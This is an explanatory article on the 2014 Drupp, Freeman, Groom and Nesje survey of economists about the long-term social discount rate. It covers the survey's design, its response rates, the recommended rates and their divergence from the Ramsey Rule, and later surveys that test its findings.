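# The Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje survey of economists on the social discount rate

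## What did the survey ask, and who answered it?

The social discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a public body reduces the value of future costs and benefits when it compares them with present ones. Governments apply it to projects such as dams, railways and cuts in carbon emissions, where the costs come early and the benefits arrive over decades or centuries. In 2014 four economists, Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje, wrote to several hundred scholars who had published on discounting and asked what rate a government should use for effects more than 100 years away. They also asked about the components of the rate, to see where any disagreement came from.

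Over a century, small differences in the discount rate make a large difference to present value. A benefit of $1 million due in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at a rate of 1.4%, about $138,000 at 2% and about $12,000 at 4.5%. A project that costs $100,000 now and delivers that benefit is worth doing at either of the lower rates, but not at 4.5%.

The 1.4% and the 4.5% come from a dispute over climate policy. In the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), the British economist Nicholas Stern called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. He treated the discount rate as an ethical question, gave the wellbeing of future generations almost the same weight as that of people alive now, and arrived at a central rate of 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus objected that the call for immediate action depended on this choice and would not hold under assumptions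 consistent with actual market interest rates and savings. His own long-term rate was 4.5%. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues treat these two positions as the ends of the debate. Nobody knew how many economists were near either end, or why. In a 2001 survey, Martin Weitzman had asked more than 2,000 economists for a single discount rate, but not for their reasons.

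Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2015) first reported the survey's answers in *Discounting disentangled*, a working paper of June 2015. A second version, the University of Oslo memorandum *Discounting Disentangled* (2015), followed that November, and the authors were still revising the paper in June 2017. The final article appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in late 2018. The results hardly changed, with a mean recommended rate of 2.25% in the first version and 2.27% in the last. The data for recomputing them are in *Replication data for: Discounting Disentangled* (2018), which has been in a public archive since October 2019.

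### Two ways to set the rate

Most of the survey's questions follow a formula that economists trace to Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving. The formula reflects two reasons for valuing a future benefit less than the same benefit today.

Pure time preference, written δ, gives future wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. With δ at 0.1%, the wellbeing of someone living 100 years from now counts about 90% as much as the same wellbeing today. With δ at 1%, it counts about 37% as much. Ramsey thought δ should be zero because he saw no reason to rank one generation above another.

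The other reason is the wealth effect. If people grow richer, an extra dollar will do less for them than it does for people now. How much less depends on g, the yearly growth in consumption per person, and on η, the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. (British government papers write it μ.) With η at 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much good from an extra dollar; with η at 2, a quarter as much. The wealth effect is η × g, and adding the two reasons together gives the simple Ramsey Rule:

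social discount rate = δ + η × g

The sum δ + ηg follows from how a planner values future consumption. The planner adds up everyone's wellbeing over time, multiplying wellbeing in year t by e^(−δt). An extra dollar for a person who consumes C is worth C^(−η) in wellbeing. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, that value shrinks by the factor e^(−ηgt) over t years. The product of the two factors, e^(−(δ + ηg)t), is the value of a dollar in year t relative to a dollar today, and it falls at the constant rate δ + ηg. Stern's 1.4% comes from setting δ to 0.1%, η to 1 and g to 1.3%.

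Economists who work this way usually take δ and η from ethical judgments about future generations, so the approach is called normative. The British Treasury and the German Environment Agency both use it. The positive approach starts from the returns on assets. A government that spends money on a project gives up what the same money would have earned elsewhere, so the rate should equal r, the return on a safe investment such as a government bond. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses similar reasoning. In Ramsey's original model the two approaches agree, because an economy that saves the ideal amount, in a world without uncertainty, ends up with r equal to δ + ηg. In real economies the two may not be equal, and economists disagree about which to use when they differ.

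Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that many discussions of discounting contained serious analytical errors, partly because they neglected how large the damage from warming might be and partly because they overlooked problems with the information that markets provide. The size of the damage affects the discount rate, because warming that slows growth shrinks the wealth effect, and warming that makes people poorer turns it negative.

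The simple rule also treats growth as certain. An extended version lets growth vary from year to year and subtracts 0.5 × η × (η + 1) × σ² from the discount rate, where σ² is the variance of growth, because a prudent planner saves more when the future might turn out badly. With η at 2 and σ at 3.6%, a value Drupp and colleagues take from the economist Christian Gollier, this lowers the rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Allowing for a rare but severe collapse in growth would lower it further.

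### The questionnaire

In a short preamble, Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje asked each respondent to answer as an adviser to an international governmental organisation that had to choose a real (inflation-adjusted) discount rate for public projects with consequences across generations. The organisation wanted a single global average for each item over a horizon of more than 100 years, so respondents could not give rates that decline over time or separate rates for rich and poor countries. The researchers acknowledged that single values leave out important complexities, but justified using them because most official guidance does too.

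The survey also asked respondents to assume certainty-equivalent amounts. A certainty-equivalent is the sure amount judged as good as an uncertain one. Suppose a project will pay either nothing or $200, with equal chances, and a cautious government values that gamble the same as a sure $80, its certainty-equivalent. Because the $80 already allows for risk, the right rate for discounting it is a risk-free rate, with no addition for the project's own risk. This assumption kept the questionnaire short, because the proper addition differs between a railway and a sea wall, and covering it would have required many more questions.

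One respondent objected that no certainty-equivalent cash flow exists for climate change, rainforests or coral reefs, and that people would apply the survey's answers to such cases anyway. Drupp and colleagues reprinted this respondent's long comment in 2015.

The survey's preamble has "certainty-equivalent" in the main text of the 2015 working paper and in the 2018 article, but "risk-free" in the survey text in the working paper's appendix. The difference matters little because both phrases mean a rate without a risk premium, and the question about the recommended rate has "certainty-equivalent" in every version.

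The eight questions, in order, asked for:

1. the growth rate of real consumption per person (g);
2. the rate of pure time preference for society (δ);
3. the elasticity of marginal utility (η);
4. the real risk-free interest rate (r), with a reminder that this should be a long-term global forecast;
5. the weights, adding up to 100%, that the organisation should give to normative issues, such as justice towards future generations, and to descriptive ones, such as the returns expected on financial assets;
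6. the social discount rate that the respondent would recommend;
7. the lowest and highest rates that the respondent would be comfortable recommending, which make up the acceptable range;
8. any further comments.

Question 6 asked respondents to recommend a discount rate. Under the simple Ramsey Rule, that rate is δ + η × g, so the first three answers, which gave the growth rate g, δ and η, would already determine it. Drupp and colleagues asked for it separately because they did not want to assume that respondents believed in the rule. For the same reason, they left Ramsey's name out of the questionnaire, explaining that mentioning the rule might have led people to make their answers fit it. Respondents could recommend a lower rate than the rule gives because growth is uncertain, or because unspoiled nature will become scarcer and so more valuable. They could also recommend a higher one because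 public money has better uses. The design also allows each person's recommended rate to be compared with the rate the rule gives from their other answers, and for most respondents the two differ.

Question 5 is the vaguest. A weight of 70% on normative issues could come from a utilitarian, from someone who thinks in terms of the rights of future people, or from someone who distrusts bond markets. The authors asked for a range only for the discount rate. They wanted one for every item but dropped the idea to keep the survey short.

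### Who received it

Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje identified experts by their publications, so that the choice would not depend on their own opinions of people. They took the 102 journals graded A or higher in a published ranking of 600 economics journals and added the *Review of Environmental Economics and Policy*. They then searched these 103 journals for work published between January 2000 and March 2014 that contained "social discounting", "social discount rate" or "social discount factor".

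The *Online appendix to Discounting Disentangled* (2018) reports that the full-text search produced 778 names and that a second search, for "discount rate" in abstracts only, added 241, for a total of 1,019. The authors then removed 365 people whose papers had no real bearing on the subject, for instance because the phrase appeared only in the list of references, or because the paper discounted company profits or university fees. They also removed 27 people whose e-mail addresses they could not find, which left 627.

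The selection method was broad enough to include co-authors who supplied the econometrics and never thought much about discounting, as well as a few people from law and the natural sciences. It missed anyone whose main work on the subject came before 2000, who used different vocabulary, or who published in lower-ranked journals. The journal restriction probably excluded economists in developing countries the most. Drupp and colleagues found nobody working in Africa among the respondents who gave numbers.

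### How many answered

The first e-mails went out in May 2014, with a link to an online form and a promise of confidentiality. Three rounds of reminders followed, and the authors closed the survey in November.

The survey received 262 replies in total, but accounts of its size differ because the authors count replies in several ways. The analysis used 197 replies, from 185 people who gave numbers and 12 who gave only comments. Another 27 people wrote to decline, usually because they did not think they knew enough. The remaining 38 replied when the authors followed up with non-respondents after the survey had closed, and the main results exclude these late replies.

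Not all of the 185 respondents answered every question. The figures for pure time preference come from 180 people, those for the recommended rate from 181, and those for η from 173.

These counts give the two published response rates, 30% (185 of 627) and 42% (262 of 627). The lower rate is the better guide to how much of the profession the averages represent, because the higher one includes 51 people who wrote only to say why they had not answered. The figure of "over 200 experts" in the article's abstract is also higher than the 197 used in the analysis.

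### Were they typical?

About 70% of the people on the list contributed nothing to the averages. If their views differ from those of the rest, the averages don't accurately represent the whole list. Drupp and colleagues looked for signs of such a difference by comparing groups.

| Group | Mean δ | Median δ | Mean recommended rate | Median recommended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 185 who gave numbers | 1.10% | 0.50% | 2.27% | 2.00% |
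| 58 who answered the first e-mail | 0.73% | 0.38% | 1.99% | 2.00% |
| 127 who answered later | 1.27% | 0.90% | 2.40% | 2.00% |
| 14 non-respondents who answered after the close | 1.46% | 1.00% | 2.02% | 2.00% |
| 11 members of a US advisory panel | 0.60% | 0.50% | 2.62% | 3.00% |

The most direct check for non-response bias was a follow-up with people who had not answered. Between December 2014 and April 2015, Drupp and colleagues picked 60 of them at random and contacted them repeatedly by e-mail and telephone. Of the 38 who replied, 24 only gave reasons for not answering, mainly lack of time (11) or lack of expertise (10). The other 14 supplied numbers, and 13 of them gave a recommended rate. The median recommended rate was 2%, the same as in the main group.

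That is only slightly reassuring. If opinions among these 13 vary as much as they do in the main group, chance alone could move their mean by about 0.9 percentage points in either direction, so only a large bias would have shown up. The 14 are also the most willing of the non-respondents, and 22 of the 60 never replied at all. Drupp and colleagues wrote in 2015 that so few replies allowed no robust conclusions. The reasons people gave are perhaps more reassuring, because much of the non-response seems to come from scholars who were included in the broad sample but did not regard themselves as experts.

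Comparing early with late replies uses more people. Someone who needs several reminders is nearly a non-respondent, and may think like one. The mean rate of pure time preference was 0.73% among those who answered the first e-mail and 1.27% among the rest. This difference is significant at the 10% level, a lenient standard, but not when Drupp and colleagues split the replies into two equal halves instead. For the recommended discount rate, the result is close to the threshold for significance. They reported no significant difference in their 2018 article, but had reported one in 2015, when they counted 56 immediate replies instead of 58.

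The survey's mean is probably also a little too low because Europeans were overrepresented among those who answered. They make up 49% of those who gave numbers but only 32% of those who did not respond, and they recommended a mean rate of 1.91%, against 2.60% for everyone else. Europeans are roughly 37% of the full list of 627, and giving them that weight raises the survey's mean by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The medians in the 2015 analysis showed no geographical pattern.

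Only 16 of the economists who gave numbers, about 9%, were women, compared with about 19% of those who did not respond. The authors found no effect of gender on the answers, but with 16 women they could hardly have found one unless it was very large. Environmental economists were more likely than others to reply (they made up 48% of respondents and 33% of non-respondents), but their recommended rates did not differ significantly from those of other economists.

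The last row of the table covers a panel of 13 economists, including Groom, who had advised the US Environmental Protection Agency on discounting. Eleven gave numbers, so non-response was almost absent in this one small group. Their median recommended rate was 3%, one percentage point above the median for the whole sample. This gives some reason to doubt that any group of experts would have recommended 2%, but eleven answers are too few to establish that the most prominent specialists favour higher rates.

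Drupp and colleagues conclude that the checks do not suggest "substantial and systematic unidirectional non-response biases" in the recommended rate. This is fair for the median, which is 2% among economists who replied quickly, those who replied slowly and those who replied only when chased. The mean is less certain and may be off by a few tenths of a percentage point. The evidence is more troubling for pure time preference (δ), which their conclusion does not cover. Both the mean and median of δ are higher among slow repliers than quick ones, and higher still among those who were chased. That last group gave only 12 answers on δ, so the pattern may be due to chance. If it is not, the economists who never replied would have put δ higher than the published median of 0.5%.

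## What did the economists recommend, and where did they disagree?

The median economist recommended a social discount rate of 2%, and the mean recommendation was 2.27%. Individual recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, but 68% were between 1% and 3%. Stern's rate of 1.4% and Nordhaus's rate of 4.5% had framed the climate debate. About 30% of respondents recommended Stern's rate or lower, 9% recommended Nordhaus's or higher, and the other 61% recommended a rate in between.

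| Quantity | Mean | Median | Most common | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 1.70% | 1.60% | 2% | −2% to 5% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 1.10% | 0.50% | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1.35 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Risk-free interest rate (r) | 2.38% | 2% | 2% | 0% to 6% |
| Weight on normative issues | 61.5% | 70% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Recommended social discount rate | 2.27% | 2% | 2% | 0% to 10% |
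| Lowest acceptable rate | 1.12% | 1% | 0% | −3% to 8% |
| Highest acceptable rate | 4.14% | 3.5% | 3% | 0% to 20% |

Weitzman's 2001 survey had a mean of 3.96%, a median of 3% and answers from −3% to 27%, though 2% was the most common answer there too. Drupp and colleagues suggest that their figures are lower because they asked specialists instead of economists in general, because younger economists favour lower rates, and because the Stern Review and other new work changed some minds. They doubt that the fall in interest rates since 2001 explains much of the difference, because the respondents who relied most on markets should then have given the lowest rates, but they gave higher ones.

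The growth forecasts were close to past growth, but 55 respondents expected less than 1.3% a year, the lowest rate the UN's climate panel had projected in 2000. Three of them expected consumption to shrink. The mean forecast for the risk-free rate was 2.38%, above the 1.8% that government bonds had returned worldwide since 1900. Drupp and colleagues suspect that some respondents mistakenly forecast the return on riskier investments.

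Answers on η are harder to interpret, because η can express a dislike of inequality between generations, of inequality among people alive today, or of risk. One respondent said that, under his own value of η, what the poorest billion people would pay for a benefit should count 20 times as much as what the richest billion would pay. Few studies that put a money value on public benefits make this adjustment, and he thought it dangerous to adjust for wealth between generations but not within them.

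### Pure time preference

The most common answer on δ was exactly zero, given by a quarter of the economists, according to Nesje, Drupp and colleagues in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, which compares the survey with a later one of philosophers. Others chose a tiny positive number, so 38% of all answers lie between 0% and 0.1%. The rest range up to 8%, and the high answers raise the mean (1.1%) to more than twice the median (0.5%).

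An analyst who takes the mean as the profession's view will give the wellbeing of people living 100 years from now roughly half the weight that the median gives it. At the mean of 1.1%, their wellbeing keeps about 33% of its weight. At the median of 0.5% it keeps about 61%, and at the most common answer, zero, it keeps all of it.

Some respondents explained their numbers in comments. One economist saw no reason to treat generations unequally. Another proposed about 0.2% to allow for catastrophic risk, much as Stern had based his 0.1% on the chance of human extinction. This differs from the reason in the definition of δ, because it discounts future people for the chance that they will never exist, not for coming later. Someone who agrees entirely with Ramsey could therefore give a small positive answer. A respondent who chose 1% called it an admittedly crude way of putting less weight on very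 long-run forecasts of technology, tastes and population. Others wanted to defer somewhat to the preferences people show in their own lives. One objection to a rate of zero was that if every generation counts equally and there are enough of them, the interests of the present one carry almost no weight, even if it is the poorest.

These answers led to a dispute with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Its 2014 report had described a "broad consensus" for a pure rate of time preference at or near zero, and Drupp and colleagues replied that their results could not confirm this. Their objection looks sound for economists. If "near zero" means at most 0.1%, 62% of the respondents fall outside the supposed consensus. A limit of 0.5% would include half of the respondents, but that rate removes 39% of a person's weight over a century,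 which is too much to count as near zero here. The IPCC's description fits philosophers better, since 64% of the 14 who answered this question for Nesje and colleagues chose zero.

### What goes with a higher or lower rate

About 80% of respondents gave some weight to both normative issues and financial returns, while 14% put all the weight on normative issues and 5% put it all on financial returns. This weighting was the most reliable predictor of the rate a respondent recommended. Each extra percentage point of weight on normative issues was associated with a recommended rate about 0.02 percentage points lower, so a respondent who put all the weight on normative issues would be expected to recommend a rate about 2 percentage points lower than one who put it all on financial returns.

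Only about nine respondents were purely positive, so the estimate comes mainly from people between the two extremes. It also partly reflects different forecasts, because respondents who stressed ethics tended to expect lower growth and interest rates. When Drupp and colleagues allowed for those forecasts in a fuller analysis, the gap between the extremes shrank to about 1.4 percentage points. Even this analysis accounted for only 37% of the variation in recommended rates, so two economists with the same forecasts and the same split between ethics and markets could still recommend very different rates.

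The same analysis helps to explain why Europeans recommended lower rates than other respondents. Europeans put more weight on ethics and had finished their doctorates more recently, and the authors found no significant European effect after controlling for both. The 50 respondents known to have finished a doctorate after 2001 recommended a mean of 1.84%, compared with about 2.3% for those who finished earlier.

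### The mismatch with the simple Ramsey Rule

The economists' mean recommended rate was 1.21 percentage points lower than the simple Ramsey Rule implies from their own answers. When Drupp and colleagues applied the rule to each person's answers, the results had a mean of 3.48% and a median of 3%. Putting the three median answers into the formula instead gives 0.5 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.1%, almost exactly the median recommendation.

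The medians mislead when combined because they come from different people. Suppose three economists all expect growth of 1.6%. The first gives δ = 0 and η = 2, which produces a rate of 3.2% under the rule. The second gives δ = 0.5% and η = 1, which produces 2.1%. The third gives δ = 2% and η = 1, which produces 3.6%. The median δ is 0.5% and the median η is 1, which combine to 2.1%, but the median of the three individual rates is 3.2%. One high answer is enough to raise a person's rate, and many respondents gave at least one.

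Only 36 respondents, 21% of those for whom the comparison is possible, recommended exactly the rate that the rule gives. Another 97 recommended less, and at most 39 recommended more. An exact match is a strict test, because someone whose answers imply 2.1% fails it by recommending a round 2%, but rounding cannot explain an average gap of 1.21 points. Under the rule, raising either δ or the wealth effect by one point would raise the recommended rate by one point. On average, respondents whose δ was one point higher recommended a rate only 0.32 points higher, and those whose wealth effect was one point higher recommended a rate only 0.11 points higher.

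Setting the rate equal to the risk-free interest rate does only a little better, matching 47 respondents, 18 of whom also match the Ramsey formula. Drupp and colleagues also tried mixing the two rates according to each respondent's own split between ethics and markets, but this accounted for just nine more people. They checked how long respondents took to complete the survey and found no sign that rushing explained the mismatches.

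The textbook reason for recommending a rate below the simple rule is uncertainty about growth. With the median η of 1 and growth volatility (σ) of 3.6%, this uncertainty lowers the rate in the extended rule by only 0.5 × 1 × 2 × 0.036² = 0.0013, or 0.13 percentage points, about a tenth of the average gap. Drupp and colleagues calculated how volatile growth would have to be to explain each low recommendation. A volatility of 3.6% or less was enough for seven people, and 9% or less was enough for 41. The mean across all 97 was 11%. If growth averaged 1.6% with that volatility, consumption would fall by more than 9% in roughly one year out of six.

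Rare disasters could lower the discount rate more than ordinary fluctuations in growth do. If η is 1 and growth is otherwise steady at 1.6%, a 1% chance each year of consumption falling by half would lower the rate by about one percentage point. About half of that reduction comes from lower average growth, which some respondents may already have included in their answer on g. Drupp and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have had such disasters in mind, but the survey had no question about them.

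Respondents gave several other reasons for a low rate:

- Nature will become scarcer. If that raises the value of a forest by 1% a year, discounting its benefits at 3% comes to the same thing as holding its value fixed and discounting at 2%. One economist who recommended 3% said he had already lowered it for this reason and would go much lower, possibly to zero, for purely environmental benefits.
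- The rate should decline with time, because growth may slow and because uncertainty about it accumulates. A single figure for more than 100 years then has to be lower than today's rate.
- The people affected may be poorer than those who pay. One respondent wanted a negative rate where rich people pay now to help poor people later, which is what the Ramsey formula itself gives if g is negative enough for the people concerned.

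Economists who raised scarcity recommended rates 0.97 percentage points lower on average than others, and those who raised uncertainty or declining rates recommended rates about 0.7 points lower. These differences are no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for the weight each economist put on ethics, so the technical arguments may be part of a broader concern for future generations rather than separate causes of a low rate.

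Those who recommended rates above the rule mostly argued from what public money could earn elsewhere. One wanted to use one rate to screen out public projects that yield less than private investment, then a different rate to judge the rest. Consistent with this argument, the group above the rule gave financial returns an average weight of 50%, compared with 38% in the group below it.

A few economists rejected the method of adding up discounted wellbeing. One proposed first setting physical limits, for example on climate change and species loss, and using discounting only to compare options within those limits. Another would show politicians the feasible paths of consumption, temperature and income distribution and let them choose.

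Drupp and colleagues conclude that the simple Ramsey Rule is an inadequate guide for governments. Their survey is good evidence that respondents don't follow the rule themselves, since most recommended a discount rate different from the one it gives with their own inputs, and many could explain why. The survey is weaker evidence about which fuller formula should replace the rule, because respondents' rates were both above and below the rule's, for reasons that no single extension covers.

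### Recommending a rate and accepting one

The economists look much closer to agreement on the range of rates they find acceptable than on the single rate they recommend. A rate of 2% is acceptable to 77% of them, the highest share for any rate. Stern's 1.4% is acceptable to 58% and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%. Nesje and colleagues add that fewer than two-thirds would accept 3%, and fewer than a fifth would accept rates above 5%. Drupp and colleagues base their claim of "a surprising degree of consensus" on these ranges.

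Accepting a rate is weaker than recommending it. An economist whose best answer is 3.5%, with a range from 2% to 5%, counts among the 77% who accept 2%, even though it is the lowest rate he would accept. Economists who are unsure are also more likely to be counted as accepting any given rate, because their ranges are wider. The 77% does show that most of these specialists would find a government's use of 2% defensible, though almost a quarter would not.

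The survey's most quoted figure of this kind is that 92% of respondents are comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%, but this does not mean that they would all accept the same rate. A respondent counts towards the 92% if their acceptable range includes any rate from 1% to 3%. Someone who accepts 0% to 1% and someone who accepts 3% to 5% therefore both count, though no rate is acceptable to both. The survey did include such pairs, with one person's minimum above another's maximum.

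### Combining the answers

A government that wants a single discount rate has to combine the economists' answers. Drupp and colleagues choose 2% because it is the median, the most common answer and the most widely accepted rate. There is a democratic argument for the median, since majority voting would tend to select it. But the median ignores how far away the other answers are, and a well-known alternative takes those distances into account.

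Weitzman averaged discount factors instead of discount rates. A discount factor is the value today of a dollar due in the future. If one expert favours a rate of 1% and another 3%, their factors for a dollar due in 100 years are 37 cents and 5 cents, which average about 21 cents. The single rate that gives 21 cents is 1.57%, whereas the average of the two rates, 2%, would give 13.5 cents. The 3% expert's factor is already close to zero, so the average depends mostly on the 1% expert, and more so over longer horizons. In *How certain are we about the certainty-equivalent long term social discount rate?*, Freeman and Groom (2016) start with experts at 2% and 6% and calculate a combined rate of 3.98% for next year, 2.67% at 100 years and 2.17% at 400.

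Two members of the survey team, Freeman and Groom, had already argued in *Positively gamma discounting* (2014) that whether this is the right way to combine opinions depends on what the experts disagree about. They noted that experts could have answered Weitzman's question with either ethical views or forecasts of interest rates. If the experts differ over values, they have no true answer to converge on. Asking more of them measures the disagreement more precisely but doesn't reduce it, so the calculation should include the full spread of opinion. Averaging the discount factors is then defensible, though contentious. In one model that supports it, the experts trade consumption with each other over time, and the more patient ones end up with most of the consumption in the distant future. The model yields Weitzman's equal weights only if each expert's share of wealth is inversely proportional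 to their δ. It also requires every δ to be above zero, a condition that a quarter of the economists in the 2014 survey would not meet.

Forecasts are different because there is a fact to be right or wrong about. Time will show what interest rates turned out to be, and until then each answer is an estimate with some error in it. If the errors are independent they largely cancel out, and the average of many forecasts is much more reliable than any one of them. What should lower the long-run rate is then the uncertainty that remains about the average, not the spread of individual answers. For n independent and equally good forecasts with a standard deviation of σ, Freeman and Groom give the rate for a horizon of H years as

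combined rate = mean forecast − 0.5 × σ² × H / n

Experts read the same papers and make the same mistakes, so their replies should count as a smaller number of independent answers. Yet even when Freeman and Groom counted Weitzman's 2,160 answers as only 12 independent ones, the combined rate declined slowly. The choice of method had a large effect on policy. Averaging discount factors made the social cost of carbon (the discounted damage from one more tonne of emissions) three times as high as treating the answers as forecasts did.

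The 2014 answers had a mean of 2.27% and a standard deviation of 1.62%. If they were all forecasts, and together held as much information as 12 independent ones, a rough calculation with the formula gives a rate of about 2.16% at 100 years. If they were all value judgments and followed a gamma distribution, the type of curve Weitzman fitted to his data, averaging the discount factors gives about 1.5%. A benefit due in a century is worth nearly twice as much today at the lower rate.

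A recommended rate usually combines a testable forecast of growth with an untestable judgment about δ, and four-fifths of the respondents said that both kinds of consideration should count. For such cases, Freeman and Groom recommend a mixed method, which makes the combined rate fall more slowly than averaging the discount factors would. Drupp and colleagues found no theory for weighting the experts in such a mixture, so they used the constant median of 2%. They noted that under a declining rate, a project that passes a cost-benefit test today may fail when a later government repeats the calculation, even if nothing else has changed. A constant median avoids this problem, but they also noted that it is inefficient because it passes over arrangements that patient and impatient people would both prefer.

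## How well do the answers measure expert opinion?

Every method of combining the answers relies on respondents having understood the questions in the same way and being the right people to ask. Neither is certain, and the answers are twelve years old. Later surveys of economists, philosophers and people who work with British discounting rules provide a partial check on these concerns.

### Time preference or the risk of extinction

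Drupp and colleagues asked for one rate of pure time preference (δ) and did not ask separately about the chance that humanity, or organised society, comes to an end. Pure time preference and this risk both reduce the weight given to the distant future, and they do so in the same mathematical form. If h is the yearly chance of the end, the probability that anyone is still there after t years is e^(−ht). A planner who multiplies wellbeing in year t by both this probability and e^(−δt) gives it a weight of e^(−(δ + h)t). Somebody who answered 0.5% might therefore have meant δ = 0.5% and h = 0, or δ = 0 and h = 0.5%.

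A positive h, like Stern's 0.1%, is compatible with counting all generations equally. For that reason, Freeman and Groom (2026) keep h out of δ in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British Treasury. If many respondents included h in their answers, the median of 0.5% overstates economists' support for discounting later lives just because they come later.

Some respondents did include extinction risk in their rate of pure time preference. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) report in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* that it was the most frequent reason given by economists and philosophers who argued for a positive rate. One philosopher called "shoehorning existential risk into the discount rate" reasonable. But 180 economists answered the question and only ten of the economists' comments dealt with pure time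 preference, so nobody knows what most of them had in mind.

The size of the overstatement depends on how likely the respondents thought extinction was. Stern's 0.1% a year amounts to a 9.5% chance within a century, and subtracting 0.1 percentage points from every positive answer would lower the median only from 0.5% to 0.4%. The astronomer Martin Rees put humanity's chance of surviving the century at about even, which Freeman and Groom convert to an extinction risk of 0.7% a year, more than the median answer. An economist who answered 0.5% solely because of extinction risk would have to believe there was a 39% chance of extinction within 100 years. Probably few do, so extinction risk is unlikely to explain most of the 0.5%.

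Answers on δ can also include ordinary mortality, since people discount their own futures partly because they may die. A respondent who based δ on the preferences people show in their own lives would have included this risk. Freeman and Groom argue against including it, using an example of two societies with the same population and living standards. In one, everyone dies at 65 and is replaced by a newborn; in the other, this happens at 70. Wellbeing is identical at every date, yet a rate based on mortality would discount the future more heavily in the first society.

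Mixing in extinction risk does little harm to the recommended social discount rate. Extinction would end a project's benefits, so it is reasonable to discount for that risk, whatever the discount is called. The confusion matters more when someone puts the survey's 0.5% into a model that already allows for catastrophes. It also matters which catastrophe a respondent was thinking of, because the chance of a disaster that people survive lowers the risk-free rate rather than raising it, as extinction risk does.

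The best defence of the 0.5% figure comes from a new survey that the same two authors ran for their report. The survey's introduction described pure time preference as a measure of society's impatience and put catastrophic risk in a separate term. The median δ was again 0.5%, but the introduction also told respondents that this was the current official value, which may have influenced their answers. One respondent still mentioned extinction as a possible part of δ, before choosing a value between zero and 0.1%.

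### A rate that leaves out project risk

The 2014 question was about certainty-equivalent amounts, so the 2% includes no allowance for risk. Many appraisals instead use expected benefits, the average over good and bad outcomes, so their discount rate has to include an allowance for risk.

Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022), in *The Discounting Premium Puzzle*, explain why this allowance should differ between projects. More intensive-care beds are most useful in a pandemic, when the economy is doing badly. A bigger railway line is most useful in a boom. Even if both have the same expected benefits, the beds are worth more, because they help when people are worst off. The standard formula is

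project's discount rate = risk-free rate + β × π

where π is the extra return required for bearing the risk of the economy as a whole, and β measures how strongly the project's benefits rise and fall with the economy. In American data, β is about 2.3 for rail transport and −0.3 for hospitals.

In February and March 2021, Gollier and colleagues e-mailed 5,392 economists from the top tenth of a worldwide publication ranking, whether or not they had ever written about discounting. The first question was whether governments should adjust the discount rate to a project's risk. Of the 948 who answered (17.6%), 76% said yes, as did 73% of the 663 who finished the questionnaire. Those who said yes then gave separate 10-year rates for a sure benefit, a railway, health care and public debt, as well as a rate for climate damages. Those who said no gave one rate for benefits in 10 years and another for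 benefits in 100 years.

Drupp and colleagues therefore left out risk, which most economists want the rate to reflect. The omission matters for a railway, where the mean rate was 3.38%, compared with 2.30% for a sure benefit. The mean was 2.79% for health care. For climate damages it was 2.28%, practically the same as for a sure benefit. If these economists are a guide, adding risk to the 2014 question would have changed the average answer for climate policy very little.

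It is less clear that the respondents had worked out the risk. In most climate models, damages grow with the economy, so β is positive and the discount rate should be higher. But if the main uncertainty is how strongly temperature responds to carbon, cutting emissions brings the largest benefits in a future that warming has made poorer, and β is negative. The respondents may have thought these effects cancel out. They may also have chosen a low rate on ethical grounds, or from what Gollier and colleagues call a "green bias".

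Their adjustments were small for the other projects too. With π at 2% and plausible values of β, the formula gives railways a rate 4.6 percentage points above that for health care, and climate projects a rate 1.6 points above it. The respondents put railways only 0.6 points above health care, and climate 0.5 points below it. This gap is the puzzle in the paper's title. Freeman and Groom suggest that economists may distrust β because it explains differences in share returns poorly. A question about risky projects in the 2014 survey might have produced answers that were hard to interpret, which partly justifies leaving risk out.

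Some economists may also have included a premium for risk in their 2014 answers. Of those in the 2021 survey who wanted a single rate for all projects, about 34% based it on the average cost of capital, which includes such a premium, and 29% based it on the government's borrowing cost, which mostly doesn't. An economist who thinks in terms of one all-purpose rate may well have given that rate in 2014, despite the instruction about certainty-equivalents.

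Gollier and colleagues also thought that Drupp and colleagues had nudged respondents towards the Ramsey Rule by asking for the values that go into it. If so, the nudge was weak. About four-fifths of the 2014 respondents recommended a rate different from the rule's, and the mean recommendation was nearly the same in 2021, when respondents weren't asked for those values.

### Why the answers varied less than in 2001

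By leaving out risk, the survey may have made economists look more united than they are. Weitzman's 2001 question was about the expected benefits of limiting climate change, so each answer reflected a view on risk as well as time. The standard deviation of the answers he received was 2.94 percentage points, compared with 1.62 in the 2014 survey. Economists' views might have converged between the surveys. Drupp and colleagues might also have found less disagreement because they asked specialists, or because their question excluded disagreement about risk.

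The 2021 survey helps separate these explanations because the same economists gave rates for both climate damages and a sure benefit. Most were not specialists, and on average they rated their familiarity with social discounting at 3.9 out of 10.

| Survey | What the rate was for | Mean | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman, 2001 | Expected benefits of climate action | 3.96% | 2.94 |
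| Gollier and colleagues, 2021 | Climate damages | 2.28% | 2.22 |
| Gollier and colleagues, 2021 | A sure benefit in 10 years | 2.30% | 1.72 |
| Drupp and colleagues, 2014 | Certainty-equivalent amounts in more than 100 years | 2.27% | 1.62 |

The standard deviation falls by 1.32 points from the top of the table to the bottom. Of this, 0.72 points is the difference between Weitzman's answers and the 2021 answers to a similar question, which Gollier and colleagues take as a sign of convergence. Another 0.50 points is the difference between the same people's answers to two questions in 2021, and this is the best available estimate of the effect of leaving out risk. The remaining 0.10 points is the difference between the broad group of 2021 and the specialists of 2014, so specialisation seems to explain little.

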